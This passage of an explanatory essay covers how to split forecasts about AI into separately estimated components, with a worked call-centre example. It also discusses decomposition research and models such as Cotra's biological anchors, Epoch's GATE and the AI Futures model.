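| Good enough | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Affordable | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Firms hand over half their calls | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The law allows it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
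| All four | 0.54 | 0.102 | 0.321 |

The four averages are the same as before, but the forecast has risen from 27.5% to 32.1% because the speed of AI progress affects all four components in the same direction, so they tend to succeed together. If the systems are good enough, the probability of the fast world rises from 50% to 56%, which raises the chance that they are affordable to 91%. If the first three components hold, the probability of the fast world is 82%. The client should therefore have multiplied about 0.90, 0.91, 0.44 and 0.88.

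Multiplying the four specialists' probabilities would have been right if each had assumed that the earlier components held. Instead, each gave an average over all possible outcomes, including those in which earlier components failed.

A shared cause can also pull components in opposite directions. If fast progress provoked a backlash, the probability that the law allows the change might be 0.7 in the fast world and 1.0 in the slow one. The lawyer's average would still be 0.85, but the forecast would fall to 27.4%, almost the same as the simple product. A backlash is a realistic possibility, since the sponsor of AB 1609, California's 2026 law on access to human customer service, presented it as relief from frustrating chatbots.

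### Which specialist to ask again

To find out whose time is worth buying next, the client can move one component at a time between its slow-world and fast-world values and leave the other three at their averages:

| Component moved | Forecast at slow value | Forecast at fast value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good enough | 24.5% | 30.6% | 6.1 points |
| Affordable | 24.5% | 30.6% | 6.1 points |
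| Firms hand over half their calls | 13.8% | 41.3% | 27.5 points |
| The law allows it | 25.9% | 29.2% | 3.2 points |

The money is best spent on another day of the call-centre consultant's work. Even if she only narrowed her range from 20–60% to 25–55%, the combined forecast's spread would shrink by about 7 points, more than it would with perfect knowledge of the technology.

But changing one component at a time hides the effect of their shared cause. Say the client will start retraining her staff only if the forecast passes 50%. No single component can raise it that far, since even the best case for adoption gives 41%, but the fast world as a whole gives 54%. So she would benefit most from learning which world she is in, although the table makes technology look unimportant. She could ask the speech researcher for an early sign that would distinguish the two worlds, such as whether voice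 scores keep rising at their 2026 pace.

### How to put the questions

A client can avoid most of these problems by asking the questions in a fixed way:

1. Write one resolution rule and send it to everyone.
2. Write a short description of each world and give every specialist the same text. For example, "In mid-2029 voice agents settle 95 of 100 billing disputes correctly, and a call costs $1."
3. Ask each specialist for a probability that assumes the description is true and the earlier components hold. Tell them not to lower it because the description might be wrong.
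4. Ask somebody else, usually an AI researcher together with a superforecaster, how likely each world is.
5. Before anyone multiplies anything, ask every participant for a direct forecast of the whole question.

Collecting all the specialists' answers before calculating the forecast is important because someone who sees a result that looks too strange can always find a reason to adjust an uncertain input until the result looks reasonable.

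If the direct forecasts average 10% and the calculation gives 32%, neither is automatically right. The client should ask the direct forecasters which component they think is too high. If they name one, the specialist who estimated it can reply. If they accept every component but still reject the total, they may know of a step the list leaves out. If nobody can find a missing step, the client should report both numbers.

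Conditional questions are also more useful for decisions. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't help an official much in judging whether a given policy would change that chance.

### Whether splitting a question improves the answer

Researchers have tested combining answers, though mostly on a different kind of question. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people, recruited through a university newspaper, estimate ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, and others estimated parts that a formula then combined. MacGregor and Armstrong measured error as a ratio, so an estimate of half or double the true figure has an error of 2.

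| Quantity | True value | Error, direct | Error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

Splitting a question into parts improved the estimates for five of the six quantities in the millions or more, but worsened them for three of the four small ones. One of the parts in the immigration question was the US population, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of two. Errors in the parts multiply, so two parts that are each 20% too high make the answer 44% too high.

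These results give little reason to think that splitting will improve a forecast of AI's share of support calls, which has to lie between 0% and 100%. They give more reason to think it will help with quantities that almost nobody can picture, such as the compute needed to train a general AI. MacGregor and Armstrong mention that tiny probabilities might count as extreme too, but they didn't test any.

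Participants in MacGregor and Armstrong's experiments estimated every part of a problem themselves, without being specialists in any part. A chip engineer and a lawyer who each answer only their own part might do much better. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest using different experts for different parts, but their experiments don't show whether this works.

MacGregor's review of this research, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, advises splitting a question only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also recommends getting several estimates and splitting the same question in more than one way. A client can check whether splitting is likely to help by asking several people to estimate each part and the whole. If they disagree more about the parts than about the whole, the direct forecast is probably better.

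The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a method for choosing which questions to ask. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about what events would most change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their minds. A question's value of information is roughly the product of these two estimates, so it is low for an event that would change someone's mind completely but will almost certainly never happen.

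Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. However, informativeness here means how much forecasters expect to change their minds, and they could become less accurate. The most informative question, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, scored only 6.3% of the maximum, so most of the uncertainty would remain whatever the answer.

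The method took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A client can do something similar by asking each specialist which event in the next year would most change her probability.

### Cotra's model and its weakest input

The best-known forecast of advanced AI to combine separately estimated parts is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors. It estimates when somebody could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, which Cotra defined as software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. It has four parts:

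| Part | Who knows most about it | Where Cotra's figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed with 2020 methods | Neuroscientists, AI researchers | A weighted average of guesses based on the brain, a human lifetime and evolution |
| Price of compute | Chip engineers | Past prices and expected improvements |
| Spending on the largest training run | Economists, company finance staff | $1 billion in 2025, rising towards 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
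| Progress in algorithms | AI researchers | Mostly one paper on image recognition, adjusted by judgment |

Cotra was not a specialist in most of these subjects and was open about it. In passages Hadshar quotes, she says she hadn't interviewed any hardware experts about prices and had spent the least time on algorithms.

Algorithms turned out to matter most. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports John Crox's comparison of the model's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, they expected effective compute (compute adjusted for algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

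The effect on the date is easy to calculate. If general AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute available in 2020, then

years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth)

The answer is about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives 13 years. All the corrections together moved the median date in Davidson's version from 2043 to 2030. The comparison shows that an input was wrong, but it doesn't show that the rest of the model is right, because that date hasn't resolved.

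The image-recognition paper misled Cotra because it measured how much compute researchers needed to match an old result. Later work found that progress looks much slower on easy tasks like that than on hard ones. She had lowered her estimate of the rate of progress further, reasonably arguing that a narrow task is easier to improve on than a general one. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the model for using single numbers instead of ranges for compute prices and progress in algorithms, which made it overconfident.

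### Other people's numbers in the same model

After the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest cause was slower spending growth. Cotra expected spending on the largest training run to double every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters' answers implied a doubling every 8.4 years. Over a decade, spending would grow 16-fold at Cotra's rate and slightly more than double at the superforecasters' rate.

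The superforecasters' starting point was also too low. They expected the largest training run to cost $35 million by the end of 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. They did better than Cotra on algorithms. Their answers implied that the compute needed for a task would halve every 1.6 years, which is closer to Epoch's estimate of 0.75 years from past data than Cotra's range of 2 to 3.5 years.

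The institute also tried the same forecasters' answers in Epoch's Direct Approach model, which estimates the compute requirement from the way language models improve with scale instead of from biology. Hadshar reports those results too:

| | Cotra's model | Epoch's Direct Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, original inputs | 2050 | 2036 |
| Median date, superforecasters' inputs | About 2090 | 2065 |
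| Chance by 2070, superforecasters' inputs | About 35% | 53% |

One group's answers gave dates 25 years apart, depending on the model and on the inputs the group hadn't supplied. When the institute asked the superforecasters directly for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, the median was 3.75%.

Some of that gap comes from definitions. Cotra's model estimates when enough compute will be affordable, while the direct question required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year. The same people gave 13% when asked about artificial general intelligence, which is still far below 35%. Hadshar thinks the forecasters would probably have rejected some of Cotra's assumptions. Their doubts were evidently about something other than the inputs they supplied. It could have been a missing step or just a feeling that the answer was too strange, so someone should have asked them.

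### GATE and the AI Futures model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) joins a model of how compute produces better AI, a rule for how better AI automates work, and a model of economic growth. These form a loop in which investors buy compute, AI takes over tasks, output rises, and investors can afford more compute.

A chip specialist can check the part of the forecast about compute, and an economist the part about growth. Connecting the two parts requires a rule for what share of tasks AI can do with a given amount of effective compute. Nobody can measure that share for systems that don't exist yet, so the forecasting team's judgment probably matters most there.

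Epoch AI also ran a version of its model that allows for nervous investors and the time workers need to change jobs. World output still grew 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks. The economists in the growth survey expected 3.3% a year in the United States even with rapid AI progress. Their rapid scenario may involve automating far less than 40% of tasks, so the first question for both groups is what share of tasks they have in mind. Epoch concedes that no single model can include every bottleneck. In an outside review that Epoch published, the economist Ben Golub valued the equations as "a starting point to argue about".

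The AI Futures Project's model concentrates on AI research. In its first stage, AI takes over the programming at an AI company. Next, AI takes over the choice of experiments, which the group calls research taste, and then it improves itself until it far exceeds people. (This outline needs checking against the group's documentation.) METR's time horizons provide evidence about programming, and compute specialists can forecast how many experiments a company could run. There is much less evidence about how much progress would speed up if research taste improved, so the model has to rely on the group's own estimates for that.

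The group also has to choose what time horizon to require, and changing that requirement has already moved its dates by months. Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects serious self-improvement to begin at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, but that the corresponding figure on METR's graph might be very different. A client comparing two of the group's statements should check which measure each one uses.

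### When multiplying goes wrong

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, and he won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster divides an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and multiplies them to get a result that is far too low.

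One cause is the mistake in the call-centre example. A candidate who has passed three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chances at the next one should rise. If the six probabilities had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, their product would have been 14%.

Another cause is that people rarely give probabilities as high as 98%. Suppose the lawyer divides her component into federal law, state law and the courts, and gives each an 85% chance of allowing the change. Her total falls from 85% to 61% and the simple forecast from 27.5% to 20%, although she has learned nothing new. She would have to give each part about 95% to keep her original total. After splitting a component, a specialist should multiply the parts back together and check whether she still believes the result.

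A low probability for a chain of several steps is sometimes correct. For example, only about one in twenty of the beginners in the virus-laboratory trial completed all three core tasks. So the fact that Carlsmith's argument about misalignment has six steps doesn't refute his 5% estimate. A critic has to say which step's probability is too low, or what the steps leave out.

A list of steps usually describes only one route to the event. The client's list assumes that firms decide to hand over their calls, but many firms hire outside call centres, which could switch to AI without asking them. If that route has a 10% chance of producing the same result when the main one fails, the forecast rises from 32% to 39%. Cotra's model also omits alternative routes. In a footnote to another post by Hadshar, Cotra says she expected the model to underestimate the chance of transformative AI by about 2075,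 because people might have found a completely different method by then. She expected it to overestimate the chance in the first few years, because it also leaves out steps such as testing and regulatory approval.

Specialists can also make inconsistent assumptions. The consultant may assume a recession, in which firms are desperate to cut costs, while the analyst assumes a boom that keeps chips expensive. Even one person's answers can conflict. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that growth would exceed 15% in some year was 3.75% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100. The second figure can't be lower, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The experts made the same error, giving 16% and 10%. Asking for two related probabilities is an easy way to find such conflicts before the numbers go into a model.

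The final figure will also look more exact than it is. If all four specialists in the example were wrong by 5 percentage points in the same direction, the simple product could range from 20% to 37%. Splitting the question doesn't remove overconfidence either. MacGregor and Armstrong's participants expected 33% of their split estimates to be within 10% of the truth, but 9% were. So the client should tell her board that the probability is about one in three, not 32.1%. She can explain that this combines roughly 55% if AI improves quickly and 10% if it doesn't, and that most of the uncertainty within each scenario is about what firms will do.
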